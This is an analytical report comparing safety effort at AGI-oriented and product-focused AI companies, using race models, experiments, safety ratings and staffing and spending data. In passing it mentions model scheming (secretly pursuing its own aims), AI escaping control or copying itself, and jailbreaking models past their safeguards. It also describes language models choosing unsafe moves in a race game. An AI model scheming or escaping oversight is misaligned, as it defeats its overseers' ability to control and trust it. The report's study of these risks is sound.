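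In the model, reaching AGI has a positive expected payoff if the number of firms is below a critical market size. Above that size the expected payoff is negative, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explained in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm even if it stayed out of the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions on it. It could also explain why they ask for regulation, since a rule that binds everyone relieves each firm of the pressure to keep up.

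The effect of extra money also depends on the critical size. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They can also make it safer when there are few firms, because each firm can afford to spend more on both safety and speed, but they make it more dangerous when there are many. A wealthy AGI laboratory might therefore be more careful than a poor one in a market with few firms and less careful in a market with many, even if its aim is the same in both.

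Every firm in this model wants AGI, so the model cannot be used to compare AGI developers with product companies. Safety effort can still vary widely among these firms, even though their aims are identical, as one would expect if competition matters more than aims.

### A worked example

The following example is original to this report. Two firms each choose a speed s between 0 and 1. A firm's chance of winning is its share of their total speed, so a firm at 0.3 beats a rival at 0.1 three times out of four. The winner then causes a disaster with probability equal to its speed. A safe victory is worth V to the winner and W to the loser. If either firm causes a disaster, both lose D.

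Suppose both firms are at speed s and one considers going slightly faster. Each unit of extra speed raises its chance of winning by 1/(4s). Winning instead of losing is worth (1 − s)(V − W). D cancels out of this comparison because both firms are equally likely to cause a disaster if they win. The extra speed has a cost as well. The firm already wins half the time, and going faster makes those victories more likely to end in disaster, which costs it V + D. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

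(1 − s)(V − W)/(4s) = (V + D)/2,

which simplifies to

(1 − s)(V − W) = 2s(V + D).

| What the firms believe | Loser keeps (W) | Disaster costs (D) | Speed, and risk of disaster (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| They will share a product market | V/2 | 0 | 20% |
| The winner takes everything | 0 | 0 | 33% |
| The winner takes everything, and a disaster costs as much as the prize is worth | 0 | V | 20% |
| The winner takes everything, and a disaster costs three times the prize | 0 | 3V | 11% |

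Belief in AGI can raise or lower safety effort. Compared with firms that share a product market, firms that expect the winner to take everything are less careful if they ignore the loss from a disaster, equally careful if that loss would equal the prize, and more careful if it would exceed the prize.

In this example, a bigger prize increases speed only if the harm from a disaster doesn't grow in proportion. Multiplying V, W and D by a thousand leaves s unchanged. With W = 0, a prize equal to D gives a speed of 20%, while a prize ten times as large as D gives 31%. An AGI developer who talks only about the enormous benefits is closer to the second case.

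Adding firms raises the risk here too. For n firms the condition becomes (n − 1)(1 − s)(V − W) = ns(V + D). With W = 0 and D = V, speed rises from 20% with two firms to 25% with three and 29% with five. Each firm's expected payoff from the race is 0.2V with two firms, zero with three, and −0.14V with five. A firm that quit the five-firm race would do even worse, because the other four would still cause a disaster 27% of the time and it would have no chance of the prize. This is a simple version of Dziuda's reasoning, except that taking part in the race, rather than AGI itself, has a negative value.

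The result that fear slows firms down holds only if each firm can reduce the danger through its own caution. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the shared catastrophe cancels out of the decision, so fearing it more does not slow the race. This applies to a developer who thinks a rival would cause the same disaster anyway, but not to one who thinks its own testing would prevent it.

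### Races that unfold over time

If the two firms in the example agreed to go equally slowly, each would still win half the time and both would be safer, so all the danger comes from their rivalry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes two ways that rivalry creates danger. A laboratory wants to beat the others to a commercial prize, and it bears only part of the risk that its speed creates.

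Gan models three laboratories during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the laboratories race, the period lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the probability would be 4.1%. The gap between these outcomes has two causes, one of which is the contest for the prize. Removing the contest first closes more than 90% of the gap, while removing it second closes a smaller share. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

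The contest's share is large in large part because of the numbers Gan chose. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would put half their computing power into research. Impatience and the shared risk could explain less than a tenth of this haste, so the prize accounts for the rest in the model. The laboratories' final payoff excludes income from customers, so the model cannot show whether relying on sales would make them more careful.

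In Gan's baseline, each of three laboratories spends 5% of its computing power on safety. Raising this to 25% at all three reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%, a much smaller reduction than slowing down achieves. This matters when judging companies by their safety budgets, because a developer could spend heavily on safety and still undo most of the benefit by moving too fast.

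The laboratories in Gan's model choose a research share once and keep to it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily in the background, and whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If that risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind Fudenberg and Koh mainly study. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but the leader can wait for safety research to catch up, and this "pacing" is an equilibrium. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and pacing are equilibria.

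Suppose that progress at full speed would increase both firms' profits by 10% a year, and that safety research advances half as fast as AI can. Two firms that start level with safety research are then better off pacing than racing forever if racing carries an effective disaster risk of more than 5% a year. This supports the idea that people who expect danger will take more care, even if they don't care about anyone else. But in the middle range, two firms with the same beliefs about AGI may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do.

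Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden progress makes pacing harder, because a firm can build a lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, find that knowing about rivals makes the race more dangerous. The teams in their model choose once and can't punish anyone for speeding up, so this knowledge gives them a reason to take risks but doesn't make an agreement easier to keep.

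All these results follow from assumptions. A model can show that a winner-takes-all prize increases haste when firms give little weight to disaster, but not how much the head of a real laboratory thinks the loser would keep, or whether that person is trying to maximise an expected payoff at all. Neither can be inferred from calling a company "AGI-oriented".

### What product markets reward

In a product market, a developer that loses the race often still has income from its products. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models this by separating the income that developers earn from intermediate products in every round from the prize at the end. Product income makes losing to a reckless competitor less damaging, because a careful developer keeps that income. It also gives developers more to lose from recklessness, because one that causes a disaster loses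 both the income and the prize.

Product companies also face penalties that the simplest race models omit. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, describes these penalties. If customers can tell which products are safe, they avoid the others or pay less for them. A company that sells a dangerous product damages its reputation and may have to compensate victims or face new regulation. These penalties matter more to a company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years.

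To add such a penalty to the worked example, suppose that a failure costs the firm responsible D in lost customers and costs its rival nothing. The equilibrium condition becomes (1 − s)(V − W) = s(2V + 3D). With W = V/2 and D = V/2, speed falls from 20% to 12.5%. If customers never discover the failure, the penalty disappears and speed returns to 20%.

Buyers often don't discover in time that a product is unsafe, because complex machine-learning systems are as hard for them to judge as aviation software. Askell and colleagues add that the developer may not understand the risks either, and that an overconfident company will underinvest in safety even if its customers would pay for more. Waiting for accidents to show which products are dangerous is tolerable when the faults are minor, but not when they are irreversible.

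Developers have less incentive to invest in safety when the harm falls on people other than their customers, even if everyone can see the harm. Faulty brakes endanger pedestrians as well as the driver who chose the car. Courts are the customers for pre-trial risk assessment software, but defendants are hurt when it is biased. Future generations can also be harmed, and they cannot boycott or sue the company responsible.

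Liability law is supposed to make companies pay for such harm, but they can only pay what they have. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) puts the cost of the COVID-19 pandemic to the United States at $16 trillion and notes that AI might help someone release a more destructive virus. A company with $100 billion in assets could cover about 0.6% of that cost. Once the damage from a possible disaster exceeds what a company owns, the company would pay no more if the disaster were ten times worse. Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, likewise describes lawsuits as useful but secondary, and favors administrative regulation if only one of the two can be chosen.

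This limit matters for the claim that fear of AGI makes developers careful. For a company that cares only about money, D can never be larger than what the company stands to lose, however many people a disaster would kill. Fear of catastrophe slows a company much further only if its leaders care about harm the company will never pay for. Askell and colleagues think people in AI companies do care about such harm, and describe the assumption of pure profit-seeking as a worst case.

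Drug companies also benefit from reaching the market quickly, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure have made drug companies bear more of the cost of failure. If so, the reliability of product companies depends on such institutions, and developers of new AI products may have little of the same incentive to make them safe where those institutions are missing.

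An AGI developer could escape these pressures even where they exist. Askell and colleagues consider the possibility, which they regard as speculative, that one system suddenly leaps years ahead of all others. Its owner could profit by undermining competitors or seizing resources, with little need to please customers, and the law might respond too slowly. Askell and colleagues also note that companies entering a market late often do better than pioneers, because they can learn from the pioneers' mistakes. A developer who expected the same of AGI would have much less reason to hurry.

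### Experiments on race behaviour

No known experiment has tested whether people behave more or less safely when the prize in an AI race is larger, or when the same task is described to them as a race for AGI rather than as ordinary product development.

The closest study of behaviour is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online. The researchers paired participants and told them they represented companies competing for "technological supremacy". In each round, Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, or 50 in a tie.

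A winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose everything in a setback. The probability of this setback was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90%. Participants chose Unsafe 64.0%, 55.8% and 56.4% of the time respectively. The researchers had predicted that participants would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they were not. A separate test of participants' appetite for risk did not predict their choices either. The researchers added the 10% version later, and participants chose Unsafe significantly more often in that version.

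The payments help explain why so many people took the risk. In a nine-round game with a maximum risk of 90%, against an opponent who always plays Safe, always playing Safe guarantees 59 units. Always playing Unsafe earns about 12 on average, because the winner loses everything nine times out of ten. But playing Unsafe just once earns about 99 despite the risk, because it breaks the tie and the winner takes everything.

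The opponent's behaviour had the clearest effect on participants' choices. The odds of a participant choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. The effect of falling behind, which gives the study its title, is less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, those further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe next, but this was barely significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Both findings came from analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance.

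The setback also hurt only the person who had taken the risk, so the experiment does not show how people behave when their haste endangers everyone. All participants faced the same prize and the same talk of supremacy, so the experiment cannot show how either affected risk-taking. A direct test would change one of these at a time and keep the other rules the same, for instance by giving the loser half the prize in some games. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* cites earlier studies of other contests in which people often took more risks when the rewards were closer to winner-takes-all. These studies give some reason to expect the same in an AI race, but the contests rarely involved developing a technology over many rounds.

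Survey researchers have varied how they frame an AI race for the public, but not for developers. In a 2018 survey of Americans, GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* randomly assigned respondents to consider different arguments about an AI arms race between the U.S. and China. This can measure how the arguments affect public opinion, but not how they affect the people who decide how long a laboratory tests its models.

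Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, varied the framing of the same race game, but used seven language models as players. They told some models that their company's executive believed either that rivals do better through mutual restraint or that they do better only at each other's expense. In games with three to five players, the link between a model's position in the race and its unsafe choices varied with the model and with the executive's stated belief. Changing only the labels for the two options could also alter later choices, and models that recalled the rules correctly sometimes lost track of the game. The models' choices are poor evidence of what people running companies would do.

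## Ratings of companies' safety practices

Three groups outside the industry score AI companies on safety or a closely related subject, and together they cover 20 companies. Readers can sort the scores by whether a company aims at AGI or at products, though none of the groups set out to make that comparison.

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, rated the frontier safety frameworks of 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI, had a panel of experts grade nine companies' safety practices for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their main models.

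The table classes a company as an AGI company if its leaders have publicly named AGI, superintelligence or an equivalent as a goal. This test is looser than the four signs (mission, measures of success, revenue and release practice), and it includes mixed cases such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The table lists Mistral and three Chinese developers as unclear because their aims are harder to determine.

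| Company | Group | SaferAI: frameworks | Future of Life Institute: practices (out of 4.3) | Wan and colleagues: transparency (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AGI | 34% | 2.66 | 46 |
| OpenAI | AGI | 33% | 2.28 | 35 |
| Meta | AGI | 21% | 1.32 | 31 |
| Google DeepMind | AGI | 20% | 2.01 | 41 |
| xAI | AGI | 16% | 0.65 | 14 |
| Magic | AGI | 11% | – | – |
| G42 | Other | 24% | – | – |
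| Microsoft | Other | 18% | – | – |
| Amazon | Other | 18% | – | 39 |
| NVIDIA | Other | 16% | – | – |
| Naver | Other | 10% | – | – |
| Cohere | Other | 8% | – | – |
| IBM | Other | – | – | 95 |
| Writer | Other | – | – | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Other | – | – | 66 |
| Midjourney | Other | – | – | 14 |
| Z.ai | Unclear | – | 0.88 | – |
| Alibaba | Unclear | – | 0.87 | 26 |
| DeepSeek | Unclear | – | 0.47 | 32 |
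| Mistral | Unclear | – | 0.33 | 18 |

### What companies promise

SaferAI took its 65 criteria from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking, which have managed serious risks for decades. The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them (putting safeguards in place) and governing the whole process. A company gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 25% for a partial answer with few details, and 100% only for an exemplary one. Vague wording lowers the score, so a company that says it "may" do something scores lower than one that says it "will".

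The median score was 18%, and no company reached 50% in any category. The standard is high, but a company that copied the best of the twelve on each criterion would score 54%.

The six companies in the AGI group average 22.5% and the other six average 15.7%. Anthropic and OpenAI account for most of the difference. Without them, the AGI group averages 17%. With so few companies, a gap this large could also be due to chance. Of the 924 ways to divide the twelve scores into two groups of six, 81 (about 9%) give the first group at least as large a lead in average score.

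The result also depends on how the companies are sorted. Microsoft could belong in either group, but moving it makes little difference, changing the averages to 21.9% and 15.2%. Grouping Anthropic with the other companies, on the grounds that its legal purpose omits AGI, would make a large difference, changing the averages to 20.2% and 18.3%.

G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, came third, but SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework before rating it, which may have influenced the score. Leaving G42 out lowers the second group's average to 14%, so any favouritism would have made the gap between the groups look smaller.

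The four headings give a more interesting result than the totals:

| Heading | AGI group | AGI group without Anthropic and OpenAI | Other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 22.8% | 19.8% | 10.5% |
| Analysing risks | 22.0% | 20.8% | 11.7% |
| Treating risks | 23.2% | 15.0% | 18.2% |
| Governing the process | 22.8% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

Even without Anthropic and OpenAI, the AGI group scores nearly twice as high as the other companies on identifying and analysing risks. It scores lower on safeguards and much lower on governance.

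Meta and xAI were the only companies to publish concrete scenarios of how a catastrophe might happen. But xAI said only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards", and scored 0% for measures against theft of its models. Amazon got the highest score for these measures, 74%, after devoting nearly three pages to them and naming particular encryption standards. NVIDIA, the chip maker, did best on risk culture, partly because it promised regular safety drills. G42 was the only company with a dedicated committee of managers for AI risk. Microsoft scored highest for internal audit, on which OpenAI and Meta scored 0%.

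Companies like Amazon and Microsoft probably had much of this machinery before they wrote a framework, because their business customers expect secure data centres and audited accounts. People who talk about AGI, by contrast, have spent longer imagining how it could go wrong. This is weak evidence that a company's aim affects the kind of safety effort it makes, since each group has only six members and one or two companies can move an average by several points.

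### Why Cohere came last

Of the twelve developers, Cohere comes closest to being purely deployment-oriented, and it scored lowest. This is partly because its framework excludes risks from radiological and nuclear weapons and from AI that acts on its own or copies itself. Cohere argues that studies of whether such capabilities will arise and cause real harm are immature and often lack "clear theoretical threat models".

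This is a reasoned position. If Cohere's customers use its models to search documents and draft emails, planning for a model that escapes human control may look like wasted effort. Cohere is not careless about risk in general. SaferAI gave it the highest mark of any company for ranking risks by severity and likelihood.

However, poor evidence about a danger does not show that the danger is small, and a company that waits for mature studies will always respond late to new dangers. Cohere could meet this objection by testing its own models for the capabilities it excludes, but it scored 0% on SaferAI's criteria for testing capabilities, the lowest mark of the twelve companies rated.

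Cohere's score therefore reflects both a real gap in its safety framework and a disagreement about what such a framework is for. SaferAI assumes in its criteria that every developer should plan for loss of control. Someone who thinks a business tool doesn't need such planning would still want Cohere to check that its models haven't become capable enough to need it.

### Promises to stop

Eight of the twelve companies' safety frameworks set conditions for halting development, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Five of those belong to the AGI group and three to the other companies (G42, Microsoft and NVIDIA). The framework from Magic, which makes AI for programmers, is among the eight even though it scored only 11% overall.

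xAI is the one AGI company missing from METR's list. Yet SaferAI gave its highest mark for halting, 50%, to four companies including xAI, whose framework says it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are unjustifiable. The other three were Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all of which have since weakened their pledges to pause, along with Google DeepMind.

A company's actions can also be very different from its framework. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, although the company's framework commits it to sharing such results. An earlier draft of the framework included specific danger thresholds, which the final version omitted. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

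SaferAI's method could also underrate a company that has careful procedures but does not publish them. SB 53, a California law, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own framework, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to promise as little as possible. Established product companies with decades of experience of being sued may be more cautious about this than young laboratories, so the method could underrate them in particular.

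### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute rates more than companies' safety frameworks. Its staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The evidence goes up to 3 June 2026 and includes company documents, news reports, safety benchmark scores, and answers to the institute's own survey. Seven experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best, and each chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged them. In early December 2026, the institute still listed these ratings as its latest.

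Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66, a C+. The five companies in the AGI group average 1.78, and the other four average 0.64. At first sight, this is strong evidence against the claim that aiming at AGI makes companies careless.

But the other four are not product companies in the relevant sense. DeepSeek's founder and Alibaba's chief executive both talk about AGI, and the institute kept DeepSeek in the index partly because of its investment in research towards superintelligence. The Independent quoted the institute's complaint in the previous edition, from December 2025, that "companies accelerate their AGI and superintelligence ambitions" without a credible plan to prevent catastrophe. In effect the institute treats all nine companies it rates as AGI companies, and they include no supplier like IBM or Cohere.

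The index is more useful for comparing companies that have the same aim. Anthropic and xAI both want to build AGI, so that aim cannot explain the 2.01-point gap between them. This gap is 86% of the full 2.33-point range from Anthropic to Mistral. xAI also finished below Z.ai and Alibaba.

Changes over time also suggest that ratings depend on more than a company's basic purpose. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI, which has renamed itself SpaceXAI according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*, fell from fourth to seventh. A company's basic purpose rarely changes in seven months, so these shifts may reflect changes in its managers, its rivals, the laws it has to obey or the evidence available to the panel.

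The grades also vary by domain:

| Company | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | D |
| Meta | D− | F |
| Z.ai | C− | F |
| Alibaba | C− | F |
| xAI | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D− | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

Current harms is the domain closest to product reliability. It covers safety benchmarks, users' privacy, the marking of AI-generated content, serious incidents and military use. OpenAI and Google DeepMind score only slightly higher than Z.ai and Alibaba in this domain, but much higher on existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human ability. Meta ranks fourth overall but scores lower than Z.ai and Alibaba on current harms.

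This could mean the leading AGI companies put their extra effort mainly into catastrophic risks. However, ratings in the two domains rely on different kinds of evidence. Anyone can run a benchmark on a Chinese model, whereas credit for existential safety depends largely on what a company chooses to publish. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek have published no frameworks and leave much of existential safety to Chinese regulators.

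### How the institute's priorities affect the grades

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai were the only companies to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, and they are also the top five in the ranking. Companies get credit for answering, which is one of the 37 indicators, and their answers give the panel evidence on matters outsiders cannot easily see, such as whistleblowing and safety teams. xAI dropped three places in the first edition for which it did not return the survey. Companies that care about safety may be more willing to answer, so answering may not be why these five rank highest, but not answering makes a company look as though it neglects safety.

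Another indicator is whether the company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. A company whose purpose is to build superintelligence can hardly sign. Such companies score lower on this indicator because of their aim, so it cannot help show how that aim affects safety practices. However, it is one of ten indicators in its domain and cannot have changed the grades much.

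The panel's members have their own views on AI risk. The Future of Life Institute quotes one of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, as saying that companies were planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Another, David Krueger, started a well-known public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. People who worry about catastrophe know a great deal about preventing it, which is a good reason to ask them, but a panel of hospital managers or bank auditors would probably have given more weight to whether the systems work.

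The institute admits that panellists' backgrounds shape their judgements and that it cannot check companies' claims. It also says that its preference for things it can document may undervalue safety culture. This matters when comparing AGI-oriented and deployment-oriented companies, because a company's aim is supposed to affect its safety investment through its culture.

### What companies disclose

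Companies that sell to businesses score highest in the third rating. Wan and colleagues asked 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's flagship model. Of these, 34 were about what went into the model (such as training data and computing power), 30 were about the model itself, and 36 were about how people use it. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time.

IBM scored 95, the highest mark since the index began in 2023. Writer scored 72 and AI21 Labs 66, while the average for all 13 companies was 40.69. xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney tied for last with 14. The researchers classify a company as enterprise-focused if it offers programmers access to its model but has no consumer app. The four that qualify (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68, compared with 33.4 for the five companies in the AGI group.

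Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information. A bank that builds a model into a service takes on the model's risks, so it wants to know where the data came from and how the developer tested the model. Someone making pictures for fun has little use for these details. This is the best support in the ratings for the idea that customers make developers careful.

Even so, it supports a narrower claim than the usual one. Midjourney also makes its money by selling a product, and it tied for last. Mistral, which sells to both businesses and consumers, scored 18. Scores seem to depend on whether a company has customers who can use the information and insist on getting it.

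The selection of companies also makes the enterprise group look better. Of the 23 companies the researchers contacted, only seven agreed to submit a report. According to Stanford CRFM, the university centre that publishes the index, those seven included all four enterprise suppliers in the index. The researchers also scored six important companies that had not submitted reports, none of them enterprise-focused. Cohere, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Apple declined to take part and received no score. One company that declined said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for enterprise-focused companies.

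The index therefore includes reluctant laboratories but leaves out reluctant business suppliers. If Cohere, Microsoft and NVIDIA had been in the enterprise group and scored 20 points each, for example, the group's average would have dropped from 68 to 47.

A company can also raise its score by writing its own report, because it can reveal facts that outsiders would never find. The seven companies that did so average 54, while the six whose reports the researchers wrote average 25. Who wrote the report does not explain all the differences in scores, however. Google, Meta and OpenAI wrote their own reports and average 36, while Anthropic scored 46 without writing one, although its staff commented on the researchers' draft.

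### Openness and safety

A company earns a point in the transparency index for disclosing information, regardless of what the information shows. If it reports exactly how much electricity it used, it gets the same credit whether the figure is large or small. A cautious company that keeps its methods secret will score poorly.

At least 17 points of the 26-point gap between Writer's and Anthropic's scores come from questions about what went into building their models. Writer and IBM answered every question on computing power, while Anthropic and OpenAI answered none. Information about what went into a model matters to competitors, copyright lawyers and environmental groups, but has little to do with whether the model is dangerous.

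The gap between the groups shrinks on the ten questions about risks and safeguards in the model. IBM still leads with nine points, but Anthropic and OpenAI have seven each, ahead of AI21 Labs with six, Amazon with five and Writer with four. Google has three, Meta one and xAI none. The AGI companies are again spread across almost the whole range.

The size of a company's models may affect its rating more than whether it aims at AGI or deployment. IBM put the total cost of its model at $10 million, and Writer reported $7 million to $8 million. The companies thought to use the most computing power disclose the least about it, and Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies see it as a competitive advantage. A developer with a small model has fewer secrets worth keeping, and it may also need to persuade customers to trust a lesser-known supplier.

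The scores changed a lot between 2024 and 2025, while the companies' businesses stayed much the same. IBM rose from 64 to 95, while Meta fell from 60 to 31, OpenAI from 49 to 35 and Mistral from 55 to 18. The scores changed partly because the questions did, with 55 of the 100 new and only nine unchanged. But companies also stopped disclosing facts they had once published. OpenAI, for instance, stopped naming the provider of its computing power.

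Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly reflect how much priority each company gives to transparency. They note that on most topics one company discloses nearly everything and another almost nothing, which would be odd if shared pressures determined how much companies disclose. This fits the hypothesis that a company's leadership matters more than its aim, though they did not test it. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's home page, lists the December 2025 edition as the latest.

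### Why the order changes with the measure

Five companies appear in all three ratings: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Of these, Anthropic ranks first and xAI last every time. The order of the other three varies a little, but the ratings are fairly consistent for AGI companies.

The three ratings differ on companies outside the AGI group mainly because they cover different ones. None of these companies appears in all three. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs lead on transparency, but neither SaferAI nor the Future of Life Institute rated them, so it is unclear how well they plan for catastrophic risks, or whether they do at all. Amazon is the only clearly commercial supplier with two scores, and both are in the middle of the range.

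A company's safety rating can depend on what the rater measures. SaferAI rated Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, at 21% against 20%, because Meta's framework describes possible disasters in more detail, while Google DeepMind's relies on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch, another rating project, also gave Google DeepMind 20% but gave Meta only 5%. It counts safety research and other conduct as well as promises, whereas SaferAI excluded research papers and model cards, partly because large companies publish more of them and would gain an unfair advantage.

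Two raters can also reach very different verdicts from similar evidence. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and much of its evidence for its safety frameworks domain. Its panel gave Anthropic a B−, whereas SaferAI gave it 34%. Some of the difference may be due to timing, since Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, after SaferAI had finished grading. SaferAI also updated its ratings in July 2026. Because the two ratings share indicators, their agreement about frameworks is weaker evidence than agreement between independent ratings would be.

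All three ratings also give little weight to product reliability, so a company would gain almost nothing in any of them from an assistant that never misstated a customer's bank balance. SaferAI's criteria concern catastrophic risks, and the transparency index rewards disclosure. The institute's current harms domain comes closest to covering reliability, but it relies on benchmarks for honesty, misuse and resistance to attack, which don't measure whether a system does the same job correctly day after day.

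## Money, staff, computing power and research papers

The most direct test of the claim would be to compare how much money, staff or computing power AGI companies and product companies put into safety. This can't be done with the published figures, because most come from companies that pursue AGI, no two are based on the same definition of safety work, and much of the work counted makes a product better as well as safer. The figures do show how large some of these efforts are, and how easily a change of definition could reverse a comparison.

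### Staff

In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies about their technical safety staff. Companies were to include only researchers and research engineers, and to count each person once, in their main team. Z.ai answered "10+", all in a Safety Center that deals with immediate product safety, such as stopping users from tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers.

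OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, including mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), evaluations of dangerous capabilities, and work against scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own aims). The list is good evidence that OpenAI employs people on catastrophic risks, but eight projects could occupy 20 people or 400. The institute's panel found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, but xAI did not return the survey, so this is weaker evidence than a count that found no safety staff.

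Headcounts can also mislead when companies do provide them. Z.ai gave its headcount as "10+", but in the same survey it ticked all five emergency measures, including a live drill in the past year and the ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours. Either a small team can do a lot or it is easy to tick boxes, and the headcount is not enough to tell which.

The institute's way of counting would particularly undercount safety work at a product company. Suppose a firm that sells software to banks has 40 engineers who test whether its assistant reports balances correctly. They belong to the product team, so the firm could truthfully report that it has no safety researchers.

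Growth also makes safety researchers' share of staff hard to interpret. If a company of 100 people has 40 safety researchers and later has 530 among 5,300, their share has fallen from 40% to 10% while their number has risen thirteenfold. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to its share prospectus, as cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most of the early employees came from the AI safety community. Former employees told her that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

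The number of safety staff is a less useful measure of safety work than it used to be, because a laboratory that hands safety experiments to AI agents could run more of them with fewer people. Anthropic estimates that its own model, Claude, led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

### Money

The totals that commentators have taken from Anthropic's share prospectus are too broad to show how much the company spends on safety. The prospectus is the obvious place to look for that figure because the law punishes companies that mislead investors. EconoTimes reports personnel expenses of $3.152 billion and revenue of $16.286 billion for the first half of 2026. That personnel total is compatible with safety staff accounting for 5% of it, or about $158 million, and with their accounting for 15%, or about $473 million.

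Anthropic also tells investors that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance their financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated public purpose. This duty gives its directors a legal reason to spend more on safety than is profitable, but does not set an amount.

Lack of money probably isn't limiting safety spending. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. He also thinks the prospectus plays down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. If he is right, documents written for investors may understate safety effort, just as documents written for the public may exaggerate it. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, a newsletter post on Anthropic's filing, that OpenAI is now expected to list in 2027. A second prospectus would make it easier to compare the two AGI developers, though neither is a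 pure product company.

The largest sum in OpenAI's survey answers comes from a separate non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation has initially committed $25 billion to health and to technical solutions for "AI resilience". In March 2026 it promised to invest at least the first $1 billion within 12 months, with AI resilience as a core focus. The AI resilience work includes independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, moved to the Foundation to lead it.

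Counting that $1 billion as OpenAI's safety budget would be a mistake, because some of it will go to health, and OpenAI's description gives no minimum for health or resilience. "Resilience" also covers more than catastrophic-risk work. One of OpenAI's examples is a youth AI safety institute run by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that advises families on media and technology.

A company's safety staff can test a particular model before release and argue for delaying it, but the recipient of a philanthropic grant usually has no influence over the launch. Grants may also replace the company's own safety spending instead of adding to it. If the Foundation paid outsiders to do $50 million of testing and OpenAI then cut its own testing by $50 million, the Foundation's spending would rise but total spending on testing would stay the same.

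### Computing power

Training and running large models requires huge numbers of specialised chips, so how a company divides them among its teams shows some of its priorities. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view that computing power is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. A record of what a company used is also better evidence than a promise. OpenAI, for example, pledged 20% of its computing power to alignment but did not meet that pledge.

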